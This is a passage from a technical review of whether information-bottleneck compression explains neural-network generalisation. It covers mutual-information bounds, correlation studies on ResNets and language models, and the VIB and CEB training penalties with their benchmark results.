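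The first step holds because a variable cannot share more information than it has. The second holds because the weights determine the encoder, and the third is Shannon's result that no code is shorter on average than the entropy. So if the encoder's weights can be stored in b bits on average, the encoder information is at most b bits. A network whose weights can be stored in a small file is therefore also compressed in the sense of the second theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues.

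The limit is loose, though. A million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits, which makes the leading term about 21 for n = 50,000, again with the constants set to 1 and 0. The encoder would have to fit into about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, to bring the term below 1, and into 90 bytes to bring it to 0.1. The inequality is also one-sided, since an untrained network with random weights has a long description but no encoder information.

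Yang and colleagues therefore look for a shorter description in the training process. They divide the training set into blocks and, before training on each new block, record how many bits are needed to encode its labels using the network's current predictions. The prequential regret is the sum of these bits minus the number needed to encode all the labels with the final network. Someone who receives the labels in this way and repeats each training step also obtains the final weights, so the extra bits must somehow include a description of those weights.

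By their theorem, the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the weights given the training inputs, measured with the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces. The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as they have under the training algorithm, given the inputs and the final weights. This condition can fail for a network that underfits, and also for one that memorises so strongly that its weights nearly identify its labels. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly, so they test how well the regret correlates with the generalisation gap, and find a strong correlation.

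They also derive two generalisation bounds from the regret, but neither can give a useful number. Both apply to a fixed pool of m training and n test examples, split at random. The distribution of weights depends on which inputs were used for training, so the message that describes the network must also specify the split. For example, a pool of four training and two test examples has 15 possible splits. If a network is wrong on exactly two of the six examples, the chance that both are in the test set is 1 in 15. The theorem for deterministic training excludes only outcomes with a probability below δ/2 times 1/15, and it divides that threshold further according to the regret, so it cannot exclude a test error of 100%.

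The same holds at every size and for any number of training errors. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits. Their theorem for training with random seeds also includes the bits needed to specify the split, and has the same defect. Yang and colleagues name a different limitation, that the bounds cover a finite test set and not the whole population.

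### Information in the weights

Another family of theorems leaves the representation out. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most

√(I(S;W) / 2n),

with the information in nats, where W stands for all the weights. The output-layer bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues has the same form. Being a theorem about the trained network, it does not suffer from the memorising encoder, whose weights contain a great deal about S. But it counts information that has no effect on predictions. A program could hide the whole training set in the last digits of a network's weights, which would make I(S;W) enormous and leave the gap as it was. For deterministic training with continuous weights, I(S;W) can be infinite.

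In 2020, Steinke and Zakynthinou avoided the problem of infinite information by using conditional mutual information. They take a pool of n pairs of examples and flip a coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set. Their bound uses the information I that the trained weights reveal about the coin flips to someone who knows the pool. I is at most n bits, so the bound √(2I/n), with I in nats, is at most 1.18. Later versions, including the first bound of Sefidgaran and colleagues, replace the weights with the network's predictions, so digits of the weights that do not affect the predictions no longer count.

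The memorising encoder outputs 1 only for training examples in class 1, so its prediction for a class 1 example reveals whether that example was in the training set. Three quarters of the pairs contain at least one class 1 example, so the predictions reveal 750 of the 1,000 coin flips. The bound is 1.02, while the actual gap is 0.5.

These theorems also have proven limits in stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, as in linear regression, and the goal is a low average loss on new data. Gradient descent succeeds in this setting with a number of examples that does not depend on the number of weights. Livni proved in 2023 that any algorithm that comes close to the best possible loss must, for some data distribution, have an I(S;W) that grows with the number of weights. With many more weights than examples, the bound is then vacuous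 even though the algorithm generalises well. Haghifam and colleagues proved in the same year that the conditional versions also cannot reproduce the best achievable error rate for gradient descent. Since the bounds fail even in this well-understood setting, a vacuous bound for a deep network is weak evidence that the network will generalise badly.

Bounds based on a network's weights have given informative values for trained networks without using the information in a representation. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network whose weights vary at random around the trained values, and they depend on how far this distribution is from a prior chosen before training. Averaged over training sets, that distance is at least I(S;W). In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of about 16% on the error of such a network at telling the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Its measured error was about 3%.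 In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds on standard image datasets by compressing the weights into short codes.

A representation can give a useful generalisation bound when its encoder was trained on other data. Suppose a frozen encoder has 32 possible outputs, and only the classifier on top is trained, using 50,000 new examples in ten classes. There are then 10^32 possible classifiers, and the counting argument that motivated the 2019 conjecture applies without changes. With δ = 0.05, the generalisation gap is at most √((32 ln 10 + ln 20) / 100,000), or 2.8 percentage points.

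## Correlations between measured information and the generalisation gap

Even when a bound is too loose to guarantee anything, its information term can still rank networks correctly by generalisation gap. Correlation studies test whether it does, and the bottleneck account predicts a positive correlation between information and the gap.

Three correlation coefficients appear in this work. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation applied to ranks, so it is 1 whenever measured information and the generalisation gap put the networks in the same order. Kendall's is the share of network pairs that the two quantities order the same way, minus the share they order differently.

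### Small networks held at the same input information

Kawaguchi and colleagues began with a small, controlled classification task. Each input was a point in the plane belonging to one of five classes, and each training set had only 50 points. For every input, the network computed the mean and variance of a Gaussian and sampled its last hidden representation from that Gaussian, so the input information was finite without any noise added for the measurement. During training, a penalty with an adjustable weight kept the estimated input information near 1.5, about half of what the networks reached without the penalty. If input information alone determined the generalisation gap, networks held at the same value would have the same gap.

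The 216 runs covered four widths, three strengths of weight decay, three training sets, three random seeds and two sample sizes for the information estimates. Kawaguchi and colleagues discarded 36 runs with training accuracy below 85%. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss, using the larger of the two sample sizes.

| Measure | Pearson correlation with the loss gap |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 |
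| Encoder information | 0.02 |
| Input information | 0.37 |
| Superfluous information | 0.38 |
| Superfluous plus rescaled encoder information | 0.41 |

Even the best of these accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the gap. Each correlation was computed from at most 108 networks, and for that many independent networks the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. The increase from 0.38 to 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that encoder information improves the prediction. The increase also depended on rescaling. The raw estimates of encoder information were so much larger than the others that the plain sum had a correlation of only 0.02, so Kawaguchi and colleagues multiplied them by a factor that gave both terms the same average. Their theorem adds the two terms in the same units, without this factor.

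The experiment's penalty held input information constant only as measured by a direct estimate on the 50 training points, so other estimates could still vary and be predictive. The correlation of 0.37 comes from a looser upper-bound estimate, which averages the logarithms of densities instead of the densities themselves and was computed on 500 fresh points. The direct estimate had a correlation of 0.29 on the fresh points and −0.10 on the training points. The measure was therefore useful only with extra data from the same distribution as the test set.

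The choice of estimator mattered again on real images. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 72 networks on MNIST and 72 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, without constraining the information. The direct estimate of input information had a Pearson correlation with the loss gap of −0.13 on MNIST and −0.21 on Fashion-MNIST, while the upper-bound estimate had correlations of 0.55 and 0.51. When encoder information was added to the upper-bound estimate, rescaling lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.64 on MNIST but raised it from 0.33 to 0.65 on Fashion-MNIST.

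### 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained ordinary deterministic ResNets of three depths (56, 83 and 110 layers) with three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes (64, 128 and 1,024), which makes 27 settings. For each setting they used five random subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 training images and four random seeds, giving 540 networks. They measured the information at the input, the output of the first convolution, and the outputs of the three blocks of layers that follow.

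Because the activations are deterministic, researchers add Gaussian noise to measure the information and must choose the noise's scale. One method chooses the most likely scale from a fixed list, given the activations, subject to the constraint that the estimated information does not rise from one layer to the next. The other method, the adaptive noise of Chelombiev and colleagues, scales the noise with a layer's largest activation. The table shows the correlations with the gap in loss for both methods, with Spearman's coefficient first and Pearson's second.

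| Measure | Most likely noise scale | Adaptive noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Input information, average over layers | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Input information, smallest over layers | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Superfluous information, smallest over layers | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Superfluous plus encoder information, average over layers | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.49 / 0.29 |
| Superfluous plus encoder information, smallest over layers | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
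| Input information at the input itself | 0.68 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.01 |

Encoder information for the whole network, which needs no noise scale, had correlations of 0.54 and 0.29.

The theorem takes the minimum over layers, and the minimum of the combined measure has the highest correlation under the first noise scale. Correlations with the gap in error rate were lower, and both coefficients for that measure were 0.76.

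### Why the ranks agree and the line does not

The average over layers has a Spearman correlation of 0.85 but a Pearson correlation of 0.21. This happens when two quantities rise together but one covers a far wider range. If five networks have gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and information values of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is 0.76. A few more extreme values would greatly reduce Pearson's without changing the order.

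The estimator makes such values likely. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to deterministic activations, the upper-bound estimate of input information works out as

V/σ²,

where V is the average squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean. For superfluous information, V is measured from the mean of each class, which gives twice the limit that Sakamoto and Sato proved. Halving the noise scale therefore quadruples the estimate. In the network with the lowest test loss, the estimates ran from 59,422 at the input to 5,703 at the last block. A dataset of 15,000 images can supply at most ln 15,000, or 9.6 nats. The numbers that correlate with the gap are thus far above any possible amount of information about the dataset, and they describe how widely the activations spread compared with the noise.

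The direct estimate cannot exceed 9.6 nats, so it has no extreme values. Averaged over layers, its correlations were 0.76 and 0.58, much closer together than 0.85 and 0.21. A high rank correlation is enough to choose between two networks. Predicting the size of the generalisation gap from the information would also require a high linear correlation, and the same relationship would have to hold for other architectures and datasets.

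### A correlation at the input

The last row of the table suggests that the choice of noise scale can produce a correlation with the gap. At the input, the representation is the image itself, so its information should be practically the same for all 540 networks. When measured with the adaptive scale, this information has no correlation with the gap, but when measured with the most likely scale, it has a Spearman correlation of 0.68.

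That correlation can only come from the noise. The procedure works backwards from the last layer, choosing each layer's noise scale so that its estimate is no lower than the next layer's. The noise scale at the input therefore depends on activations deeper in the network, so the input's estimate reflects properties of later layers. In the network with the lowest test loss, the input also had by far the largest of the five estimates, contributing more than half of the layer average. This side effect may explain much of the 0.85 correlation for the layer average.

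Which measure correlates best with the generalisation gap also depends on the noise scale. Kawaguchi and colleagues report that the best combined measure outperformed the best measure of either part alone under both scales. This holds for the rank correlations, but with adaptive noise the smallest input information alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.852, compared with 0.844 for the best combination, so adding encoder information did not help there.

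### Estimating encoder information from the path of the weights

To estimate encoder information, Kawaguchi and colleagues used SWAG to approximate the distribution of trained weights for each training set. SWAG records the weights at many points late in training and fits a Gaussian to their average and spread. The researchers then sampled weights from each Gaussian and compared each sample's log density under that Gaussian with its average log density under the Gaussians of all the training sets. The estimate is large if the weights differ greatly between training sets.

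Suppose a network has one weight, and SWAG estimates it to be near 0 for one training set and near 1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. The training set can be identified from the weight, so the weight contains ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information about it. The estimate of this information is 25 nats, because it depends on the squared distance between the two averages, and in a real network these squared distances add up over all the weights. With five training sets, the true value cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.6 nats, but in the network with the lowest test loss, the estimate for the layers up to the last block was 5.8 million nats.

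This explains why averaging the combined measure over layers does so badly. From the first block onwards, the encoder term is dozens to a thousand times larger than the superfluous information and dominates the combined measure. The minimum over layers avoids these layers. In the same network it falls just after the first convolution, where the superfluous information is 17,790 and the encoder term 3,714. For that network, the best predictor in the experiment is computed from the output of a single layer of filters, and the later blocks affect it only through the choice of noise scale.

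The SWAG Gaussian also starts from one random initialisation, although different initialisations lead to different weights. The version with the highest correlations averages over the four seeds too, so it has one value per setting at a given layer and cannot distinguish the 20 networks that share a setting.

### A smaller gap with more errors

The training loss, which any training run produces, correlated with the loss gap about as strongly as the best information measure did. In the same 540 networks, its Pearson correlation with the gap was −0.84, and that of the training error was −0.85. Networks that fitted their training set less closely tended to have smaller gaps. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss.

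Networks with larger loss gaps tended to classify new images better, with a correlation of −0.59 between the gap and test error. Given this and the correlation of 0.85 between the combined measure and the gap, the correlation between the combined measure and test error must lie between −0.93 and −0.08. Networks with more measured information therefore also tended to make fewer errors on new images in this experiment. Test loss, however, rose with the gap (a correlation of 0.65), probably because the closely fitted networks were more confident in their wrong answers.

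*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes a similar case in models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then the label. Models trained without a bottleneck penalty had both lower input information and lower accuracy than the penalised versions. The paper's explanation is that the unpenalised models had failed to capture relevant features.

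### Hyperparameters that move both quantities

If a hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training, such as batch size or weight decay) changes both the measured information and the generalisation gap, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose two networks with weak weight decay have information values of 10 and 12 and gaps of 8 and 7, and two with strong weight decay have information values of 4 and 6 and gaps of 3 and 2. The Pearson correlation across all four is 0.87, but at each weight decay strength, the network with more information has the smaller gap.

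Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks for *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied one hyperparameter at a time while holding the others fixed, computed Kendall's coefficient between a measure and the generalisation gap within each group, and averaged the results. A measure whose correlation comes from a single influential hyperparameter scores well on that one and badly on the rest.

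Kawaguchi and colleagues report only correlations over the whole grid. About 4% of the possible pairs among the 540 networks share all three hyperparameters, so the pooled coefficients almost entirely reflect comparisons between networks trained with different hyperparameters. In their plots, the networks form clusters, which they attribute mostly to batch size and weight decay.

Batch size probably has such a strong effect because it also determined how many weight updates each network received. All the networks trained for 200 epochs on 15,000 images, which is about 47,000 updates at a batch size of 64 but only 3,000 at 1,024. Training accuracy across the grid ranged from 54% to 100%. A network that makes fewer updates fits the training data less closely, so its gap is small, and its activations have probably had less time to spread. This would produce a positive correlation between measured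 information and the gap even if compression had no effect on generalisation. Comparing networks stopped at the same training loss would remove this effect, which is why Jiang and colleagues trained theirs to a common loss.

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained small recurrent networks to predict the next step of chaotic systems. Over all trained models, the loss on rotated versions of the training systems had a correlation of 0.34 with the loss on systems that the networks had never seen. Harder tasks raised both losses, and the correlation fell to 0.03 once task difficulty was held fixed. Neither loss is an information measure, but a shared dependence on task difficulty can inflate the correlation between an information measure and the generalisation gap in the same way.

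The grids also cover few kinds of data. Apart from the five-class points, the direct evidence from finite networks comes from three datasets of small images, each with ten classes. In Adilova and colleagues' experiments, the usual correlation between input information and clustering changed sign under some training settings, so a result from one grid may not hold in another. Westphal and colleagues' correlation between synergy and the generalisation gap may not hold elsewhere either, because it came from eight depths of a single design.

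### Networks trained with a bottleneck penalty

If less information caused a smaller gap, the correlation should persist when researchers change the information directly. Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this on the five-class points, using deterministic networks and sorting activations into 10 bins. For half of the networks, they added a penalty from Kirsch and colleagues that reduces the information.

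| Pearson correlation with the loss gap | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input information | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Superfluous information | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Encoder information | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Best combined measure | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Every measure lost most of its correlation with the generalisation gap. The penalty may have pushed all the networks towards similar values, leaving little variation to correlate. Alternatively, training may have rearranged the activations in ways that lower the estimate without affecting what makes the networks overfit. The correlation for encoder information also fell, although the penalty does not act on it directly, so the gaps themselves may have become harder to predict.

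All three explanations count against using these estimates to check a network trained with a bottleneck penalty, which is where people would most like to use them. The table also weakens the claim that adding encoder information improves prediction. Without the penalty, input information alone was a better predictor than any combination, and with the penalty all the correlations were close to zero.

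### Prequential regret

The prequential regret of Yang and colleagues is the number of bits it takes to encode the training labels block by block, each block before the network trains on it, minus the number it takes to encode all of them with the final network. Computing it does not require an estimate of mutual information. In their experiments, they used up to 40 blocks of increasing size and started each stage of training from the weights of the previous one. They encoded the first block by guessing uniformly among the classes, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per label when there are ten classes.

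Suppose 800 images are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 332 bits. If the next three blocks take 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits per label, the total is 1,582 bits. If encoding all the labels with the final network takes 0.1 bits per label, or 80 bits, the regret is 1,502 bits, or about 1.9 bits per image.

On the same grid of depths, weight decays, batch sizes, subsets and seeds, the regret per image had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with both the loss gap and the error gap. The Spearman correlations were both 0.88.

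This works because the network predicts each block before training on it, so the code length is a sum of losses on held-out data. On the CIFAR-10 subsets, each block is about 14% larger than the one before. The last block contains about 12% of the images, and networks that have already trained on more than half of the data encode nearly half of all the labels. The regret per image is an average held-out loss minus the final training loss, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the same training loss. The held-out loss and the test loss both measure how well the network does on images it has not trained on.

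This makes the regret, like cross-validation, a good practical predictor when no separate test set is available. Computing it takes about six times as much training as a single run. The regret is much weaker as evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation, since held-out loss would predict held-out loss under almost any theory of generalisation.

The comparison with the information measures also favours the regret. Yang and colleagues copied the information measures' correlations from the 2023 study but trained new networks for the regret, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01 and in stages instead of one run. They say the copied values use adaptive noise, but those values come from the most likely noise scale. They also left out the strongest measure from 2023. The regret beats that measure only slightly on the loss gap, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.68 against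 0.66, or about 84% of pairs ordered correctly against 83%. Its lead is larger on the error gap, with a Pearson correlation of 0.92 against 0.76.

Yang and colleagues then trained 99 ResNets on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. They varied depth, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), changing one at a time from a common starting point. The correlations were again about 0.9 or higher. Three networks with very strong weight decay had training accuracies below 25% and negative regrets, which no description length can match. The information estimates of Kawaguchi and colleagues could not be computed within 48 hours for these networks, so there is no comparison on CIFAR-100.

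More than half of the 99 networks differ only in dropout. Yang and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so they could have computed a correlation within each sweep, as Jiang and colleagues did, but they plotted the three sweeps together.

### Networks of infinite width

Both problems with the noise scale disappear when the noise comes from a network's random starting weights. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, studied infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. Across a large collection of such networks with different starting weights, the outputs for any input follow a Gaussian distribution with a known formula, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a bin width or add noise. The formula gives an upper and a lower bound on the input information of the output layer. Galloway and colleagues discarded cases where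 the upper bound exceeded the logarithm of the number of training examples.

They used these values to test the 2019 conjecture that 2^I(X;Z) limits the gap, at 95% confidence. Each network learned to distinguish two classes from one of five image datasets, using at most 2,000 training images. In one experiment they recorded the networks at five points during training, and in the other they computed the end state of training exactly. The table gives the share of cases in which the gap stayed below the bound.

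| Dataset | During training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 68.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 44.5% | 27.0% |

A valid bound would hold in at least about 95% of cases. On the house-number dataset, it failed in nearly three quarters of cases at the end of training. This is expected from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues' memorising encoder when the encoder trains on the same examples. But the bound held on all five datasets for the best-performing networks. It was often small enough to be informative, and it tended to rise when Galloway and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones.

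The bound did less well at ranking networks. When several hyperparameters varied together, it sometimes predicted the gap better than a simpler baseline and sometimes worse. Regularisation strength was the setting most closely tied to the bound. In one satellite-image task with 500 training images, raising this strength from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the bound from 50% to 23% to 15%, and the gap on noisy test images fell from 38% to 19% to 10%. Galloway and colleagues point out that only regularisation and training time varied in this example. It therefore cannot show whether compression or regularisation lowered the gap.

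### Language models

The largest networks in this literature are language models, and the outcome there is a benchmark score instead of a generalisation gap. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) compares 47 models with public weights from six families. Its estimator scales each activation vector to length 1 and assigns it to 100 random directions in proportion to how close it is to each. The input information is the entropy of the average assignment over many tokens (words or fragments of words), minus the entropy that remains when the token is known. The output information is calculated the same way, but subtracts the entropy that remains when the next token is known. Both are averaged over all layers and measured on 10,000 samples of web text.

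Models with less input information tended to score higher on an average of six benchmarks (correlation −0.38), while output information was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.08). The ratio of output to input information had the strongest correlation, 0.52, in the direction the bottleneck account predicts. This correlation appears even though the information was measured on text unrelated to the benchmarks.

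These numbers are harder to interpret than those for a classifier. The input here is only the current word, or a phrase of up to four words in some analyses, while the activations depend on up to 512 tokens of context. A low value means that activations for the same word point in different directions depending on what came before. This could reflect richer use of context rather than forgetting, and Conklin and colleagues also found that models with more information about the surrounding phrase scored higher. The data processing inequality does not apply because the activations can contain information about the next word that the current word lacks, so a ratio of 1 is not a true upper limit.

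Bigger models score higher on benchmarks and also differ in their representations. In the OLMo 2 family, whose intermediate training stages are public, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained input information and then lost it during training, while the 1-billion-parameter model did not compress appreciably. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was still gaining information late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to too little training data. They also computed correlations that control for the number of parameters, but these do not remove differences in training data, model family or later fine-tuning, and because the 47 models come from only six families, they are far from 47 independent cases.

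The strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was preference information, which measures how well the activations separate answers that human raters preferred from those they rejected. The preference data favour correct and relevant answers, so this comes close to measuring whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones. On a benchmark of following precise instructions, preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with the score, while the ratio had almost none (0.07).

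Conklin and colleagues suggest stopping pre-training when the ratio no longer improves, or using it to choose among saved versions of a model. They have not tried either. Either would be a stricter test than the correlations, because versions from a single training run share their architecture and data.

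## Test accuracy of networks trained with a bottleneck penalty

Researchers can also test the bottleneck account by adding a bottleneck penalty to the training loss and counting the errors on new data, without estimating information afterwards. Nobody can compute either information term exactly for a deep network, so the penalties act on bounds, and a network can lower a bound in ways that have little to do with information.

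### The VIB loss

The objective I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z) increases with the label term, I(Y;Z), and decreases with the input term, I(X;Z). Alemi and colleagues replaced the label term with a lower bound and the input term with an upper bound, so training maximises a lower bound on the objective.

The label term is I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)], where p(y|z) is the true probability of the label y given the code z. Computing it would mean averaging over every input that could have produced z. VIB instead trains a decoder, a second network that outputs its own probabilities q(y|z). The average of log p(y|z) − log q(y|z) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so

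I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

Because H(Y) does not depend on the network, raising the bound means lowering −log q(y|z), the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use. With two balanced classes and a decoder that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the bound is 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.85 bits. VIB rewards only label information that its decoder can use. If the decoder cannot extract the label from the code and always gives each class a probability of 0.5, the bound is 0, even if the code determines the label.

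For the input term, Alemi and colleagues used the variational upper bound, which compares the encoder's output for each input with a reference distribution r(z). They fixed r as a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The loss over N training examples is

J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)) }.

The encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each dimension of the code, and the penalty then has an exact formula:

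KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1) nats.

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input has zero penalty and carries no information about the input. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits. The penalty rises as the mean moves away from zero and as the noise shrinks, which are the two ways to make the codes of different inputs distinguishable.

Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to μ and σ, but a random draw has no derivative with respect to the parameters of its distribution. The reparameterisation trick draws ε from a standard Gaussian and sets z = μ + σε, which is differentiable with respect to μ and σ. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, z is 0.8. Raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 lowers z by 0.04. One draw of ε per example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

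### One reference distribution per class

VIB compares the codes for every class with the same reference distribution, so it also penalises the label information needed for classification. Suppose two classes are equally frequent and the code is a single number, with mean 3 for every image in one class, mean −3 for every image in the other, and noise of standard deviation 1. The code carries just under 1 bit about the image, all of it about the class, but the VIB penalty is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits.

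Fischer designed CEB to charge only for superfluous information, which is

I(X;Z|Y) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z|y)].

The distribution p(z|y) of codes within a class is unknown, so CEB trains a reference distribution b(z|y) for each class. Replacing p(z|y) with b(z|y) can only raise the average, so the result is again an upper bound. In the two-class example, references centred on 3 and −3 bring the penalty to zero. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, write the loss as

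E[−log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) (log p(z|x) − log b(z|y))].

The parameter ρ sets the weight of the penalty on superfluous information. This weight is 1 at ρ = 0 and 0.007 at ρ = 5, so a lower ρ means stronger compression.

With exact information values, VIB and CEB would have the same objective. Input information is the sum of label information and superfluous information, so a penalty of β on input information is equivalent to a penalty of β/(1 − β) on superfluous information. A VIB network with β = 0.01 corresponds to a CEB network with ρ of about 4.6. Any difference in accuracy at matching settings comes from the bounds and from how training responds to them.

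Fischer and Alemi's implementation is simple. They add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the activations f(x) of the last hidden layer and learn a mean m_y for each class. Averaged over the noise, the penalty is

½ e^(−ρ) ‖f(x) − m_y‖²,

so the network pays for the squared distance between an image's activations and its class mean. Once each learned mean settles at the average of its class, the penalty is proportional to the within-class variance, the quantity in Sakamoto and Sato's bound. This form of CEB pushes a network directly towards neural collapse. At test time Fischer and Alemi drop the noise and use f(x) alone.

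### VIB on digits and on ImageNet features

Alemi and colleagues first tested VIB on MNIST, using fully connected networks and a code of 256 numbers. They compared it with dropout and with two methods that discourage overconfident predictions. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%, and the confidence penalty penalises predictions with low entropy. Pereyra and colleagues had already published results for these methods on the same kind of network.

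| Method | Test error in Alemi and colleagues' runs | Test error published by Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| VIB, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

MNIST has 10,000 test images, so VIB made 25 fewer errors than the baseline and 4 fewer than the published confidence penalty. Alemi and colleagues attribute the differences between the two columns to slightly different hyperparameters. For the confidence penalty, the columns differ by 19 errors, nearly as many as the 25 that VIB removed. The experiment shows that VIB works as a regulariser, but it is weak evidence that VIB beats the alternatives, and Alemi and colleagues did not claim that it does.

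Test error was lowest for β between 0.001 and 0.01. The representations in these networks were far from minimal, with an upper bound of 10 to 100 bits on their information about the input, whereas specifying a digit's class takes only 3.3 bits.

For a harder test, Alemi and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the output of its last hidden layer, 1,536 numbers per image, as fixed features and trained new layers on top.

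| Classifier on the fixed features | Accuracy | Upper bound on input information |
|---|---|---|
| Original final layer | 80.4% | – |
| New layers, deterministic | 78.75% | – |
| New layers, VIB with β = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
| New layers, VIB with β = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

The network trained with the penalty was 1.4 points more accurate than the matched baseline but slightly less accurate than the unmodified network. Adding the extra layers lowered accuracy, and the penalty recovered most of the loss. Alemi and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to poorly tuned hyperparameters or too little training. More strikingly, the penalised network reached this accuracy with only about 45 bits per image, when identifying one of 1,000 classes already takes about 10.

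### CEB on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Fischer compared deterministic, VIB and CEB networks on Fashion-MNIST, training four of each type at each setting. Both penalties improved accuracy over the deterministic baseline, and CEB beat VIB at every value of ρ. The baseline had no dropout, weight decay or batch normalisation (rescaling activations over each batch), so the comparison cannot show that a bottleneck adds anything to ordinary regularisation. At each ρ, the CEB and VIB networks had nearly identical estimated input information but different accuracies, so the amount of information did not determine the accuracy.

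On CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi trained Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets, at 25 values of ρ. The 17 CEB networks that trained successfully reached test accuracies between 93.9% and 95.1%, against 94.4% for a single deterministic network. The best of 17 networks beating one baseline by 0.7 points is weak evidence of an improvement. The design of the network mattered more. Fischer and Alemi had removed batch normalisation, and a deterministic network with it reached 97.3%.

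Fischer's own CIFAR-10 experiment used a deeper Wide ResNet and a version of CEB that also learns to match labels to images. The best of three networks reached 97.51% accuracy at ρ = 0 and 97.06% at ρ = 5. Only the strength of the penalty differs between these settings, so the comparison is more informative than one with a published result for a different architecture, but the difference in accuracy amounts to 45 test images.

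The ImageNet results are stronger. CEB lowered the error of an ordinary 50-layer ResNet from 24.0% to 22.8%. The gain grew to 1.6 and 1.8 points for networks twice as wide that also trained on automatically altered images. Fischer and Alemi tried ten values of ρ per design and reported the one with the best test accuracy, which favours CEB over a baseline with a single run. But 1.2 points is 600 of the 50,000 test images, and the gain appeared in every design, so choosing the best ρ is unlikely to explain all of it.

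### Why training collapses

With ten equally frequent classes, a code that carries less than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits about the image cannot always identify its class. If the code carries 2 bits, Fano's inequality implies that any classifier using it errs on at least 19% of images. On MNIST, error rose sharply once the penalty weight β passed about 0.01. Alemi and colleagues identify this as the point where the code's information about the image drops below 3.3 bits.

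This explains why error must rise below 3.3 bits, but not why training reaches that point at such a small β. When the input determines the label, the exact objective favours the label encoder for every β below 1, as in the eight-input example. A collapse near β = 0.01 must therefore come from the Gaussian encoder, the looseness of the bound or the optimisation. In Alemi and colleagues' experiment with a two-dimensional code, the digits were still well separated at β = 0.1, so the critical β depends on more than the data.

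Training with CEB also failed at low ρ. Of Fischer and Alemi's 25 CIFAR-10 networks, only the 17 with ρ of at least 1 learned, and the other eight stayed at chance accuracy. Yet the exact CEB objective allows a network to keep all 3.3 bits of label information even at ρ = 0. Fischer and Alemi attribute the failures to the networks being too small, and Fischer's larger network did train at ρ = 0. On ImageNet, no 50-layer network trained at ρ = 0. A 152-layer network did, but only without weight decay and with a lower learning rate, and it reached about 72% accuracy.

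Training with a heavily weighted penalty is most difficult at the start. The penalty is zero when the network's code doesn't depend on its input, and if the weight is high, the first steps towards a useful code increase the weighted penalty by more than they reduce the classification loss. Fischer and Alemi therefore began at ρ = 100, where the penalty is practically absent, and lowered ρ to its target once the network had begun to learn. This made strong compression much easier to reach.

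### Lower test error and a smaller gap

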